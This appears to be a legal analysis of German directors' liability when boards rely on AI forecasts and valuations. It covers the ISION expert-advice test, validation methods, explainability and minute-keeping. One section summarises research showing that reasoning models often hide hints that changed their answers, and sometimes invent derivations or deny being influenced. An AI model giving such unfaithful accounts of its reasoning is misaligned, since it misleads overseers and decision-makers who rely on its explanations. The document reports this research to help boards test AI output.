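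The supplier's interests matter too. Suppose an investment bank provides the valuation software for a takeover and earns its fee only if the deal goes ahead. Even if the software is excellent, the bank chose its default settings, and a small change in one of them can add tens of millions to the valuation. Lange would count an adviser's recognisable interest in the outcome as a warning sign. The board can reduce the problem by having its own staff set the software's assumptions.

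**Professional qualification** is the condition that fits AI worst, because no AI system is a licensed lawyer or auditor. Strohn requires more than a licence, however, since a lawyer who specialises in residential tenancies is hardly suited to advise on a difficult question of stock corporation law. Choosing an unsuitable adviser is enough to make directors liable if the advice turns out to be wrong. For an AI system, the closest equivalent to a suitable qualification is probably evidence that it does this particular task well on data like the company's own. By that standard, a general chatbot with no record of valuing companies would be an unsuitable adviser on a valuation, however well it writes.

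Certificates could eventually help. Langenbucher thinks boards should not be blamed for the lack of certifications equating an AI system with an ISION expert. She expects such certifications to become established, mainly as a result of the EU's AI regulation, and boards would then have to take them into account. Even a certified system might not suit the question at hand.

### Whether AI can count as an expert

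KPMG Law's lawyers think that AI cannot currently replace expert advice. Their conditions for relying on a human expert resemble Strohn's, but add that nobody may specify the desired result and that the expert must give consistent answers to obvious questions from lay people. They would apply these conditions to AI only to a limited extent, because AI tools can distort data, invent facts or use unreliable sources. In their view, a wrong AI result is not comparable to an expert's misjudgement, and AI advice would not relieve the directors of liability even if the system met all the conditions.

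In *Die unternehmerische Sorgfaltspflicht beim KI-Einsatz* (2024), Kilian Pfahl, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, describes language models as text generators that predict the next probable word, so their answers often seem plausible without being correct. He calls this an "illusion of correctness" and warns that a decision based purely on AI-generated content could breach the duty of care. Pfahl also wrote that models could not validate content or reason in depth. Models have become much more capable since then, which weakens that part of the argument, but fluent writing still doesn't prove that the figures in a text are right.

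One argument against treating AI as an expert is that the ISION test relies on the adviser belonging to a profession. A lay director can trust an auditor's conclusion partly because auditors have passed examinations and must follow professional rules, but needs some other reason to trust a model. This is a better argument than AI's potential for error, since the auditor in the 2007 case was wrong too. It is also better than the argument that AI cannot pay damages, since an adviser's ability to pay is not one of the test's four conditions. Lange warns directors against relying on a claim against the adviser, which fails, for example, if the adviser never received the relevant facts.

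Other lawyers would adapt the test. Langenbucher reports that Holger Fleischer, writing about supervisory boards, and Dirk Zetzsche support applying its principles to AI, while Ulrich Noack is more cautious. Both Zetzsche and Noack doubt that computer systems could be recognised as "experts". This doubt is compatible with applying the principles to AI, because a board may have to check AI output as it would check an expert's opinion without getting the same protection if the output is wrong.

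Langenbucher considers the ISION situation related to the use of AI but not identical. The ISION directors lacked expertise and needed someone else's, whereas a board that consults a forecasting system often has the relevant expertise and wants to process more data, or process it faster. Because such a board is improving a decision within its own field, she sees even more reason to require a plausibility check. She also rejects an "AI judgment rule" that would protect boards from undetectable AI errors, because the business judgment rule's milder standard applies to the human decision.

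If an AI system wrongly tells a board that a share issue is lawful and the board goes ahead, the board has broken the law and needs an excuse. In KPMG Law's view, the AI's answer does not excuse it. Langenbucher's case for adapting the ISION test concerns forecasts and would not clearly help either. For questions that the law settles, a board should therefore ask a qualified person to answer and to take responsibility for the answer. That person may well use AI, and the directors can apply the ISION test to the person.

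### From legal opinions to forecasts

A court can later decide whether legal advice was correct, but a forecast of next year's sales cannot be right or wrong on the day the board uses it. If sales disappoint, the directors need to show that they could reasonably regard their information as adequate. The plausibility check then helps to establish that they met their duty, whereas in the ISION case it mattered only for whether the directors were to blame for a breach.

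Lange applies the same requirements to gaps in technical and business knowledge, but the level of understanding a court can expect will differ. Strohn's lay reader of a legal opinion may be an engineer, but a finance director is not a lay reader of a sales forecast, so a court could reasonably expect sharper questions from the director.

On 22 February 2011, seven months before the ISION ruling, the Federal Court of Justice overturned a judgment against a management board member who had predicted sales that did not materialise (II ZR 146/09). The appeal court had held him liable because he had ignored the forecasting techniques usual in the industry. The Federal Court of Justice held that what counts as usual is a specialist question, so the appeal judges should have heard an expert witness or explained where their own expertise came from.

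Gärtner concludes that directors risk liability if they demonstrably did not use forecasting techniques usual in their industry. The ruling does not address new methods. A board that adopts a machine-learning forecast can protect itself by running the established method alongside it for a while and asking about any large gap between the two. If most competitors later switch to machine learning, the board may instead have to justify using the established method.

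### How thorough, and by whom

A board cannot examine every AI output as closely as a takeover valuation. For Langenbucher, how closely the board checks AI depends on where the company uses it and on the risk. If a decision to borrow €300 million depends on an AI system's estimate, the board should expect specialists to test it and should spend time on the estimate itself. The board should also check more closely if the tool is new to the company, the result is surprising or the decision is hard to reverse.

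Even in important cases, Langenbucher does not expect directors to retrace the data processing. They should instead look for places where AI's known weaknesses could have affected the answer. For example, they might ask whether the data contain any period like the one the company now faces. This takes little mathematics, but it does take time and some knowledge of the business, which directors should have.

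Strohn's requirement that the director contribute implies that someone on the board has to do the checking personally. Employees can trace sources, rerun the model and list weak points. Directors can use these findings but must decide for themselves whether the advice convinces them. In court, a director who can say they asked why the forecast ignored an expiring patent, and what the answer was, gives the judges more facts to assess than one who can say only that the data team approved the model.

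The finance director could reasonably take the lead on a valuation, provided that the other directors understand the main assumptions before they vote. A second AI system could help directors find contradictions in a long paper, but they would still have to read it themselves, because a court would otherwise find that they had contributed nothing. The same problem arises if directors read only an AI-written summary of AI-written advice. A summary is legitimate for very long opinions, but directors should read the original passages that support the conclusion.

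A court can expect less checking from a board under time pressure, but probably still some. A board with two days to answer an offer could skip the comparison with past forecasts and still ask which three assumptions affect the result most. If it had known about the deadline for a month, it could hardly use time pressure as an excuse.

### Validation step by step

A plausibility check is a critical reading of the advice, while validation tests the system or its output against outside evidence. Specialists usually do the validation, and the directors decide how much of it they need and how to interpret the results.

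If the output cites documents, someone should open them. KPMG Law advises checking the context and date of each result and examining the AI's sources in detail. A genuine citation may still not support the claim. For instance, a market report may predict 8% growth, but only for Asia, or in an edition that predates a change in the law. Staff can check every source for the few figures that decide the matter. For the rest, a random sample may be enough, as long as they check more if they find errors.

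Forecasts depend on whom and what the data include. Langenbucher lists the familiar faults of statistics, such as unrepresentative samples, missing variables and measurement errors. Staff should also check which years the data cover, since a demand model built on data from 2015 to 2019, for example, would be based on a period with no jump in energy prices. A model may also confidently repeat a common error because, as Pfahl points out, nine wrong training items can outweigh a tenth that is more reliable.

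Langenbucher's example of the German fintech Kreditech shows how a pattern can be both useful and misleading. Its credit-scoring AI gave great weight to whether an applicant's computer contained a very unusual font. An online casino later turned out to use this font, so the system had indirectly detected gamblers. A typesetter with the same font would have been wrongly refused a loan. When a forecast depends heavily on a surprising variable, directors should ask what might explain it and for whom that explanation would be wrong.

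**Assumptions.** Every forecast contains assumptions, and AI-drafted papers may not separate them from facts. Staff can list the assumptions, note whether each came from the company, the model or an outside source, and change them one at a time to see how much each affects the result. If doubling steel prices changes the result by 1%, but a small change in customer numbers turns a profit into a loss, the board should spend more time on customer numbers than on steel.

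To find out whether a forecast is repeatable, as Langenbucher requires, staff can ask the AI the same question several times in different neutral wordings, and ask separately for the best case against the proposal. They should settle the wordings in advance and show the board all the answers. If five runs value a plot of land at between €18 million and €31 million, reporting only the average would hide the most useful finding, which is that something the prompts left open makes a large difference. Staff can then look for it in the workings.

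Agreement between the runs shows that the answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. If all five prompts include the same wrong floor area, the model may return almost the same wrong price five times. The other steps test whether the answer is right.

The most direct way to test a forecasting system is to compare its earlier forecasts with what happened. If the company has used the system for three years, staff can look up how far each forecast missed and in which direction. A system that overestimated sales in 11 of 12 quarters needs correcting even if each miss was small. For a new system, staff can withhold the latest data, have the system predict them, and then compare its predictions with the actual figures. If the system is a language model, the withheld data must be newer than its training data. Staff should also compare the system's forecasts with those of a simple rule,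 such as assuming that next year will be like this year. If the system does no better than the rule, the board gains little by relying on it.

When a board seeks an independent second opinion on AI advice, the second adviser should ideally form a view before seeing the first result, because later estimates tend to move toward a number already given. A second model from another supplier costs little and can reveal mistakes, but it may share the first model's training material and errors. A person who knows the industry can add facts that neither model had. For very important decisions, the board may need both.

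Under Strohn's rule for contradictory opinions, if an independent adviser finds a proposal legally flawed, the directors must drop it or commission a further review. They may not simply follow the more favourable view of the lawyer who drafted it. Business advice leaves them more room, because a sceptical forecast does not make a plan unlawful. Even so, the board should find out why the two opinions differ before it chooses between them, or the second opinion will only give the appearance of a check.

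### An example: valuing a takeover target

Suppose a management board can buy a company for €450 million. An AI tool values the target at €500 million, and the board paper recommends the purchase because the price is €50 million below value. The calculation is short:

Value = next year's cash flow ÷ (discount rate − growth rate) = €30 million ÷ (0.09 − 0.03) = €500 million

The cash flow is the money the business will generate for its owners next year. The discount rate of 9% is the yearly return the buyer requires, given the risk. The growth rate of 3% is how fast the cash flow will rise each year after that. The formula is standard and the arithmetic is correct, so checking the calculation would find no error. Running the tool ten times with the same inputs would produce €500 million each time.

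A director without financial training could begin by asking how long the 3% growth is supposed to last. The formula has no end date, so it assumes the growth continues forever. The director can then ask how fast the target has grown so far and why it should still grow by 3% in its thirtieth year as a mature business. With 2% growth, the value is €30 million ÷ 0.07, or about €429 million, which is less than the price.

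Another obvious question is whether next year's cash flow contains anything that will not happen again. Suppose a manager finds that €3 million comes from a single contract that ends after one year. The formula has treated this €3 million as income that recurs and grows forever, and so turned it into €50 million of value. A single payment of €3 million in a year's time is worth only about €2.8 million today. The table shows the value with and without the contract:

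| Next year's cash flow | 3% growth | 2% growth |
|---|---|---|
| €30 million, including the contract | €500 million | €429 million |
| €27 million, without the contract | €450 million | €386 million |

Removing the contract is enough to eliminate the apparent bargain. If growth is also 2%, the target is worth about €64 million less than the price, ignoring the small value of the one-off payment. Neither correction requires knowing how the AI tool works.

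The directors could also ask how far the assumptions can be off before the deal stops making sense. With €30 million of cash flow and a 9% discount rate, the value falls to the €450 million price if growth is about 2.3%. The recommendation therefore depends on growth staying above that rate forever, which is easier to debate than a value of €500 million. The directors should also ask who chose the 9%, because a seller's adviser would have a reason to prefer a low rate. A rate of 10% would reduce the original value to €429 million, the same as lowering growth by one percentage point. Finally, they should ask whether the buyer also takes over the target's debts, which would make the real price higher than €450 million.

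These questions match the warning signs in Strohn's and Lange's lists. The paper rested on incomplete facts about the contract, omitted a less favourable growth rate and gave no reason for the discount rate. Directors who approved the purchase because the tool had produced a figure of €500 million would be in a similar position to the ISION managers, who also accepted a convenient answer without asking questions.

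The board may still buy the company because it expects savings from combining the two businesses, which a valuation of the target alone leaves out. At 2% growth, a value of €450 million requires a cash flow of €31.5 million. The savings would therefore have to add €4.5 million to cash flow next year and grow by 2% a year after that. The directors can ask which department will deliver the savings, and by when.

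## What a board can learn from an AI system's explanation

The €500 million valuation was easy to question because the whole calculation fitted on one line. Most AI forecasts don't come with a calculation that simple, so directors have to ask for an explanation, and "explanation" can mean several different things.

Suppose the bank in Langenbucher's example asks why its model predicts that 10% of customers will leave if a small-town branch closes. The data team could reply that the model learned from 60 earlier closures and looks for similarities with them, which describes how the system works in general. The team could also reply that the prediction is high mainly because the next branch is 14 km away, which identifies the main factor behind this particular prediction. Or it could argue that people who have to drive 14 km to see an adviser will eventually try the savings bank across the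 street. This is a reason to believe the prediction, and it would be a good one even if the model had no data on distances.

A plausibility check mainly tests whether the reasons for a conclusion are convincing. Knowing what drove the output can show directors that the system relied on something irrelevant or unlawful. A general description of the system helps them judge whether it suited the question.

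Langenbucher points out that how much explanation people need also depends on who is asking. Loan applicants want to understand a decision that someone else made about them, perhaps to do better next time, and they sometimes have a statutory right to an explanation. Directors who use a forecast for their own decision may insist on an explanation or be content to know that the system's forecasts are usually accurate.

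### How the system works in general

This information comes from the supplier's documentation or from the employees who built the system. The most useful parts are often the decisions people made about what the system should learn and optimise, rather than the technical details. If a model learned from labelled examples, someone decided what the labels meant. For instance, a model that learned to identify customers who left a bank only from closed accounts would miss those who moved their salary account but kept their savings there. Someone also decided what the system should optimise. A branch model could predict how many customers the bank will lose or how much income it will lose, and these predictions may point to different branches if a few wealthy customers bring in much of the income.

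Some systems sort customers into groups without labels. If a slide calls one group "loyal older customers", an employee probably chose that name, and directors can ask what the group's members have in common.

The general description becomes less informative with neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple computing units and adjust the connections between them in response to feedback. According to Langenbucher, it is hard to isolate the influence of single variables in such a system without giving up some accuracy. Strohn (2018), in *Die Rolle des Aufsichtsrats beim Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz*, concluded that a management board can tell the supervisory board little more about a self-learning system than where the company uses it and what experience it has had with the system. That experience can still be informative, since it may include years of forecasts and their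 errors.

### What drove a forecast

Staff can test whether an input matters by training one version of the model with it and one without it. Langenbucher thinks this works while the amount of data is fairly small. Suppose the bank tries this with customers' age. On closures that were not in the training data, the full model's predictions of customer losses are off by 1.0 percentage points on average. Without age, they are off by 1.1 points, so age hardly seems to matter.

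Removing the share of customers who bank online has a similarly small effect, raising the error to 1.2 points. But when staff remove both variables, the error rises to 2.4 points. Older customers use online banking less, so each variable can largely replace the other. A board that saw only the effect of removing age would think age was irrelevant, when the model was getting much of the same information from online banking use. For the same reason, deleting age from the data does not guarantee that a model will treat older customers like everyone else.

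These comparisons show what matters across all branches. To explain the forecast for a single branch, staff can divide the prediction among its inputs. A common method called SHAP does this with a rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of joint work. Suppose a simpler model has only two inputs, the distance to the next branch and mobile phone coverage. On average it predicts that 4% of customers will leave, but for the small town it predicts 10%. The software calculates what the model would predict with neither fact about the town, with each one alone and with both. When it leaves a fact out, it fills in values from other branches and averages the resulting predictions.

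| Facts about this branch that the model uses | Predicted share of customers who leave |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Distance only | 7% |
| Mobile coverage only | 5% |
| Both | 10% |

Distance adds 3 points if it comes first (from 4% to 7%) and 5 points if it comes after coverage (from 5% to 10%), which averages 4. Coverage adds 1 point if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, which averages 2. The prediction therefore breaks down like this:

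10% = 4% (average) + 4 points (distance) + 2 points (mobile coverage)

With 20 inputs there would be more than a million combinations, so the software often has to estimate the shares.

*Blick in die Blackbox* (2019), a guide from the German digital industry association Bitkom, covers SHAP and several related methods. One of them, LIME, fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around a single case. A partial dependence plot varies one input and shows how the average prediction changes, but it can include impossible cases, such as a city-centre branch 40 km from its nearest neighbour.

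Counterfactual explanations, which the guide also covers, are probably the most useful for a board. They show what would have to be different for the output to change. Suppose the bank keeps any branch where it expects to lose at least 7% of customers by closing it. Staff vary the distance to the next branch and find that the predicted loss drops below 7% once that branch is within 6 km. The directors now know that the recommendation to keep this branch depends on distance, and that a small measuring error would not reverse it.

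Opening a counter 6 km away would not necessarily keep most of these customers. In the earlier closures, the branches that had another branch nearby may mostly have been in cities, where customers differ in many other ways. All these methods describe the model, which contains only patterns in past data. To find out whether distance makes customers leave, the bank would have to ask them or run a trial in a few towns.

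### A pattern without a reason

In the Kreditech case, any of these methods would probably have listed the unusual typeface among the strongest influences on the credit score. That explanation would have been correct, and the typeface did help to predict defaults. But until someone traced the typeface to an online casino, nobody could have told the board why the company should lend less to people with it on their computers. Langenbucher notes that the link with gambling would have interested a statistician but was irrelevant to the AI as long as the predictions were good.

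Without knowing the reason for such a pattern, a company cannot tell how long it will last or to whom it applies. If the casino had switched to a common typeface, the signal would have faded without any change in borrowers' finances. Langenbucher also suggests that online gamblers may have been overrepresented in the training data. If so, the pattern might have been weaker among ordinary applicants than in the company's tests.

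A lender might use an unexplained pattern for small loans if this is lawful and it stops when the predictions get worse. The lender makes thousands of similar decisions and soon finds out whether they were good. A board that closes 40 branches gets one attempt and may not see the full effect for years. If nobody can explain why a variable strongly influences the forecast for such a decision, the board should give that forecast less weight.

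### Sources and reasoning from language models

Working out how much each part of the input contributed to an output is much harder when the input is a 300-page board pack and the model has learned from a large part of the internet. But language models can write explanations in ordinary prose, and boards will mostly see these in the form of cited sources and written reasoning.

If a cited source supports a statement, the directors have a reason to accept it that does not depend on the model. For example, if a summary gives March as the deadline for a permit and the linked document confirms it, it no longer matters how the model arrived at the date. The citation does not prove that the model took the date from this document, since it may have added the source afterwards. This matters mainly because a list of sources can leave out contrary evidence. Five market studies that support an expansion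 do not show whether a sixth contradicts it, which is another reason for directors to ask separately for the best case against a proposal.

Many models also write out intermediate steps, called chain-of-thought reasoning, before they answer. Some products show these steps in full, while others shorten or hide them. The answer usually contains a further explanation. Either text can look like a record of how the model reached its conclusion. Researchers call such a text faithful if it accurately reports the factors that influenced the answer. Whether a text is faithful does not determine whether its argument is good.

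### Whether written reasoning reflects what decided the answer

To test faithfulness, researchers plant an influence in the prompt and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights on 498 multiple-choice questions from tests of academic knowledge and graduate-level science. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint towards a particular answer, for 41,832 runs in all. In the 10,276 runs where the hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model.

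Two kinds of hint resemble things that happen in companies. When a hint inviting the model to agree with another person's opinion changed its answer, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 53.9% of the time. For hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer, the rate was only 35.5%. An analyst who mentions that the chief executive is keen on an acquisition, or who asks a model to reconsider its own earlier recommendation, could therefore change the result without the explanation showing it.

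A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers, so directors who see only the answer would usually miss it. Keyword searches are crude, and Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 runs gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but method alone is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 60 points.

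The experiment extended 2025 work by Chen and colleagues, who had tested two models with the same six kinds of hint. According to Young, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a detailed explanation is not necessarily more accurate.

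Some explanations are misleading. *Opening the Black Box*, a 2026 survey of research on how language models reason, describes models that took an answer from a hint and then invented a derivation for it, and others that corrected a mistake internally but left it in the written reasoning. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which a model wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" in its reasoning even though a hint had affected its answer.

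Written reasoning can still be informative. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites 2025 research finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. A model is more likely to need written reasoning to work out the financing costs of a complicated loan than to give a general verdict on whether a market is attractive. The paper also cites evidence that models often keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

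The hint experiments used exam questions with four possible answers, and newer models have appeared since, so a board cannot use them to estimate how often the explanations in its own papers are unfaithful. They do show that directors cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it carefully, because the influence they would need to find is missing from the text.

Researchers can also test an AI system's written reasoning by inserting errors into it or replacing it with meaningless filler, as *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes. If the answer stays the same, the written steps probably did not determine it. Most companies could not easily do this with a commercial product, but *Position* (2026) describes a test that only requires changing the prompt. Staff change the factor that was decisive according to the reasoning and check whether the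 answer changes as the reasoning implies.

Suppose a system recommends site B for the manufacturer's new plant, and its explanation gives lower wages as the main reason. Staff can test this by making the wages in the prompt the same for all three sites. They run the old and new prompts ten times each, since the output can vary by chance. If the system picks B nine times out of ten with both prompts, wages probably did not determine the recommendation. Staff can then repeat the test with other details removed, such as a remark that the chief executive prefers site B.

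A company can largely avoid the problem for calculations. Young cites a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a question into a program, and running the program produces the answer. A board could similarly ask for a valuation as a spreadsheet with working formulas. These would show exactly how the figure follows from the assumptions, but not why the model used, for example, a growth rate of 3%.

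### Whether a board may rely on an opaque system

German lawyers disagree about whether directors may base a decision on a system that nobody can fully explain. Haas and Schmidt (2025), in *Danke für nichts?*, consider it unsettled whether an AI system's findings can count as adequate information. They are doubtful, because people can still hardly follow how AI reaches its results.

Dubovitskaya and Buchholz take the strictest position. In *The Management and the Advice of (Un)Explainable AI* (2023), they argue that the opacity of conventional AI conflicts with the duty to check expert advice for plausibility, and that explainable AI can partly resolve the conflict. According to Langenbucher, they reason that a board may not use an opaque system because people cannot verify its predictions. Pfahl adds that an opaque language model makes it harder for directors to prove they were well informed,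 and that a court could treat the lack of transparency as a breach of duty.

Langenbucher replies that the ISION test never required directors to redo the expert's work. They had to compare the result with their own experience and knowledge of the market, and they can do the same with a forecast without seeing inside the model.

She concedes that directors who sense that something is wrong cannot talk it through with a machine as they would with a person. Language models have since made such conversations easy, but the experiments on faithfulness suggest that their value is limited, because a follow-up question may produce a new argument for the conclusion without revealing what led to it. This supports the strict view on one point, that a system's explanation of itself does not make the system transparent.

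On the opposing view, evidence that a system works can replace an explanation. Langenbucher argues that explainability matters in an ordinary business decision only if it would significantly reduce the risk of a wrong forecast. Freshfields' *AI, Boardrooms and the Law* (2026) also argues that AI need not be fully explainable to support decisions. The directors' duties concern how the company manages the data and trains, verifies and deploys the model. Directors must also be able to assess the results critically and reject them if necessary.

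Strohn wrote in 2018 that a management board cannot be blamed for having no access to the inside of a self-learning system, but that it may be at fault for introducing the system, noticing a malfunction too late or covering it up. He also wanted companies to tell investors and business partners that they use such systems. He thought nobody could validly assess the risk because nobody can look inside. That goes too far for a system with a track record. If the bank's forecasts were within one percentage point of the actual loss in 57 of 60 closures, the bank knows a good deal about the risk, yet the strict view would still bar it from using the model.

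The need for a track record is also the weak point of relying on tested reliability. A bank may have closed dozens of branches, but few companies have made dozens of comparable takeovers. For a rare decision, there may be no past results to test the system against, and general benchmark scores are little help in judging its reliability in that particular case. The argument for doing without an explanation is therefore strongest for repeated decisions, but boards mostly deal with unusual ones.

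Langenbucher expects courts to look more closely the more the AI shapes a decision and the less business discretion the law allows. The drug investment prompted by AlphaFold would receive little scrutiny, while a bank that leaves most of its legally required risk measurement to AI would receive the most. She thinks directors can do without explanations, with some exceptions. Banking rules on risk management may require the bank to reproduce how a prediction was made. A bank's board also may not leave lending decisions entirely to an unexplained system if the resulting loan portfolio indirectly discriminates against some groups.

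The Code Commission takes a middle position in its guidance for supervisory boards. It accepts that it is not always clear how a model reached a result, as long as the system provides a comprehensible derivation and the board documents the results sensibly and makes them part of its wider decision process. In the German text, the model's path to a result may not always be *nachvollziehbar* (comprehensible), but the derivation must be. This makes sense only if "derivation" means reasons that a reader can follow, not a record of what happened inside the model. The guidance also asks companies to provide "explainable" tools but does not define how explainable they must be.

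The Commission's requirement of a readable derivation is easier to defend if the derivation only has to give reasons that directors can check. If the Commission meant that the derivation proves how the result came about, the experiments would contradict it, because language models can produce such a text whether or not it reflects what influenced the answer. Under the ISION test, directors likewise check whether the arguments in a legal opinion are convincing, not whether they were what really persuaded the lawyer, and the lawyer must be independent to guard against hidden influences. For AI, the closest equivalent is to check the prompt for such influences and test whether removing them changes the result.

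A derivation that people can follow should be enough for a legal argument or a valuation, provided that they check its steps and the prompt was neutral. It is not enough for a neural network's forecast. A language model's explanation of why the forecast is sensible is only another opinion, so the board still needs evidence that the forecasts are reliable. If a forecast has neither checkable steps nor a track record, directors should treat it as an idea worth investigating and base their decision on other information.

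### What a director can ask for

| Request | What a good answer proves | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the data, labels and aim of the system | Whether the system suits this type of question | Whether this output is right |
| Earlier forecasts next to the actual results | How large the errors usually are | Whether this case resembles the earlier ones |
| The inputs with the most influence on this forecast | What the model relied on | Whether those inputs cause the outcome |
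| The smallest change that would reverse the recommendation | How close the decision is, and what it depends on | Whether the company could bring about that change |
| The passages behind the main statements | That evidence supports them | Whether there is evidence against them |
| The written reasoning | That there is an argument the directors can check | What actually influenced the answer |
| A new run with the "decisive" factor changed | Whether that factor affects the answer | Influences that nobody tested |
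| A spreadsheet or program that produces the figure | How the figure follows from the assumptions | Whether the assumptions are right |

Few decisions need all of this. For the branch closures, the board would learn most from the earlier forecasts and the most influential inputs. The takeover has few precedents, so the spreadsheet and the evidence for its assumptions would be more useful there.

A supplier may refuse to disclose its training data or the model's full reasoning. The company can still compare forecasts with results and test altered prompts, because this requires only the inputs and outputs. Before buying a system, the company should check that the contract allows such tests and that it will be able to keep the outputs.

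## Recording how a decision was reached

Directors carry the burden of proof, so even those who checked AI advice carefully can lose a liability case if they cannot show, years later, what they checked. Companies usually sue only after a decision has gone badly, when many of the people involved have left. A dispute over an ordinary sales forecast shows which evidence German judges look at.

### A forecast in court

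The Bundesgerichtshof's *II ZR 146/09* (2011), which told judges to consult an expert on forecasting techniques, concerned an audit firm organised as an AG. A member of its management board had run one of its branches since 2000. In October 2002 he gave the firm's partners a plan to expand the branch from 11 to 38 employees and from 280 to 825 square metres of office space. By summer 2003 the branch could no longer reach the revenue he had forecast. The firm dismissed him that December for other reasons, closed the branch in 2004 and sued him for €820,000.

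The firm compared planned and actual results and alleged that a wrong forecast had led to the investments that caused the loss. The court accepted this as a sufficient account of the loss. The defendant said he had been well informed because he had relied on past revenue, existing client engagements, contacts with potential clients and planned efforts to win more. The appeal court found this too vague because it contained no concrete business data.

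The Federal Court of Justice thought the appeal court had demanded too much. The branch's revenue had risen from €588,000 in 2000 to €2,007,000 in 2002, which suggested that it needed more staff and space. The judges also considered the branch's dependence on one client, a bank that had supplied 42% of revenue in 2002 but only 28% in the first ten months of 2003.

The defendant's evidence lacked his written revenue plan for 2003. The appeal court had told him to submit it, but he neither did so nor described its contents, so nobody could tell which figures his forecast was based on. He did submit a plan for 2004 and budgets that estimated each employee's fees for 2003 to 2005. He also offered to prove that he had given the partners a plan for 2003.

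The Federal Court of Justice held that the appeal court should have considered whether the 2003 figures still mattered and, if so, heard witnesses. It also inferred that some reliable figures must have existed, because the partners were all auditors, the invitation to the budget talks had asked for "comprehensive" explanations, and the group's controlling company had probably reviewed the plans.

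According to KPMG Law, managers who have not adequately documented the basis of a decision cannot prove that they were well informed, and so cannot invoke the business judgment rule. The 2011 ruling is more lenient, since other documents, the accounts and witnesses can fill a gap in the documentation. But more than eight years after the defendant's memorandum, his case still had no final result.

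A gap in the record of AI-assisted work would also be harder to fill. The branch's revenue for 2000 to 2002 was in the accounts, but accounts would not show what an analyst typed into a language model or which of its answers the analyst passed on.

### How long the evidence has to last

Section 93(6) AktG sets a limitation period of ten years for listed companies and five for others. The period depends on whether the company was listed at the time of the breach, so a later delisting does not shorten it. A listed company that buys a business in December 2026 could still sue its directors over the purchase in 2036, and the case could take several more years.

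Under section 93(4), the company may waive its claims against a departing director only after three years and only if the general meeting agrees. The waiver fails if shareholders with a tenth of the share capital have their objection recorded in the minutes.

Companies should therefore keep the record of a major decision for the whole limitation period, and longer if there is a dispute. A link to a chat is useless once the subscription has ended, so staff should save the record as PDFs and spreadsheets that people can read without the tool. Directors have to return their papers when they leave, so they should know where the company stores the record. Their service contracts could give them a right to access it.

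### What minutes must contain

Section 107(2) AktG requires minutes of supervisory board meetings. The minutes must state the place and date, the participants, the agenda, the resolutions and the substance of the discussion, and the chair must sign them. Every member can demand a copy. Faulty minutes do not make a resolution invalid, but they leave the members without their most obvious evidence. The Act has no such rule for management board meetings, so the company's own rules of procedure need to require minutes there.

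A list of resolutions would not satisfy section 107(2) or help the members in court. In *Checkliste Business Judgement Rule* (Hommelhoff, Gröning and Stöhr, 2013), the company law professor Peter Hommelhoff argues that when the supervisory board makes a decision of its own, its members must weigh the alternatives themselves, not just check a proposal for plausibility. He recommends minuting the main arguments, but not necessarily who made them. The lawyers Maximilian Gröning and Sebastian Stöhr add that members should keep every document that could serve as evidence and record both the process and the result.

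Leaving names out of the minutes helps members speak freely, but each member is personally liable. A member who doubts a forecast or votes against a purchase should therefore ask for the minutes to record the objection or vote under their name.

Minutes should also show requests for information. The Bundesgerichtshof's *II ZR 78/24* (2025) holds that a supervisory board must take suitable steps to get the information it needs if the management board's reports are inadequate. Suppose the members ask whether a sales forecast came from an AI system, and nobody present knows. The minutes should record the question and the deadline for an answer, and the minutes of the next meeting should record the answer. An unanswered question that nobody followed up would count against the members.

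### The machine's log and the directors' reasons

KPMG Law advises companies to document

- who used the AI tool, when, and whether they followed the internal approval process,
- the tool's name and version,
- the prompts and the documents supplied,
- the purpose and the kind of result they wanted, such as an analysis or a letter, and
- how the user checked the result's context, date and sources.

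It also recommends saving the prompts and results as PDFs. A complete record would also include the objections people raised and the board's reasons for accepting or rejecting the result.

Much of KPMG Law's list describes what the AI tool received and produced. Software can log most of this automatically, and EU law requires some high-risk systems to do so. Such a log can be useful evidence that the tool had all the relevant documents, which matters under the ISION test, and that the prompt did not ask for a particular answer. But it does not show whether the directors debated the output or approved it unread.

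Only the directors' own reasons show that they exercised judgment. In *Beratung der Geschäftsleitung durch Spezialisten als Ausweg aus der Haftung?*, Strohn advises directors to write down how they checked an expert opinion and why they found it plausible. This makes them review their own conduct and gives them facts to present in a later lawsuit. The check has to be specific enough to the case for a court to tell whether the directors seriously dealt with the problem or used the opinion as cover.

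The sentence "The board critically examined the AI analysis and considers it plausible" would not show how the board reached a particular decision, because a company could paste it into any set of minutes. "The board assumed 2% growth because the target has grown by 1.9% a year since 2016" gives a reason that is specific to one decision and that a judge can check.

Directors should settle their reasons while making the decision. If an assistant afterwards asks a language model to explain why the board bought a company, the model will produce fluent reasons, possibly including some that nobody at the meeting considered. If the directors later notice that something is missing from the record, they should add a dated supplement and leave the original text unchanged.

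### A sample record

Suppose the buyer's management board meets on 14 October 2026 to discuss the target that an AI tool valued at €500 million and that is available for €450 million. The purchasing department expects savings of €5 million a year from combining the two businesses, but €2 million of this depends on a supplier lowering its prices. The record could look like this:

| Entry | Content |
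|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide whether to buy the target for €450 million |
| Tool and date | Licensed valuation tool, version 4.2; the head of acquisitions ran it on 28 September 2026 |
| Prompt | "Estimate the value of this company and list the assumptions that matter most" |
| Documents supplied | Target's accounts for 2016–2025 and its budget for 2027; no customer contracts, for reasons of confidentiality |
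| Output | Value of €500 million (cash flow €30 million, discount rate 9%, growth 3%); recommendation to buy; same value in ten runs; full text in the annex |
| Sources checked | Accounts match the tool's figures; customer contracts show that €3 million of the 2027 cash flow comes from a contract that ends that year; target has no debts |
| Reviewers | Head of controlling (figures and contracts); finance director (assumptions); all members read the output and the review |
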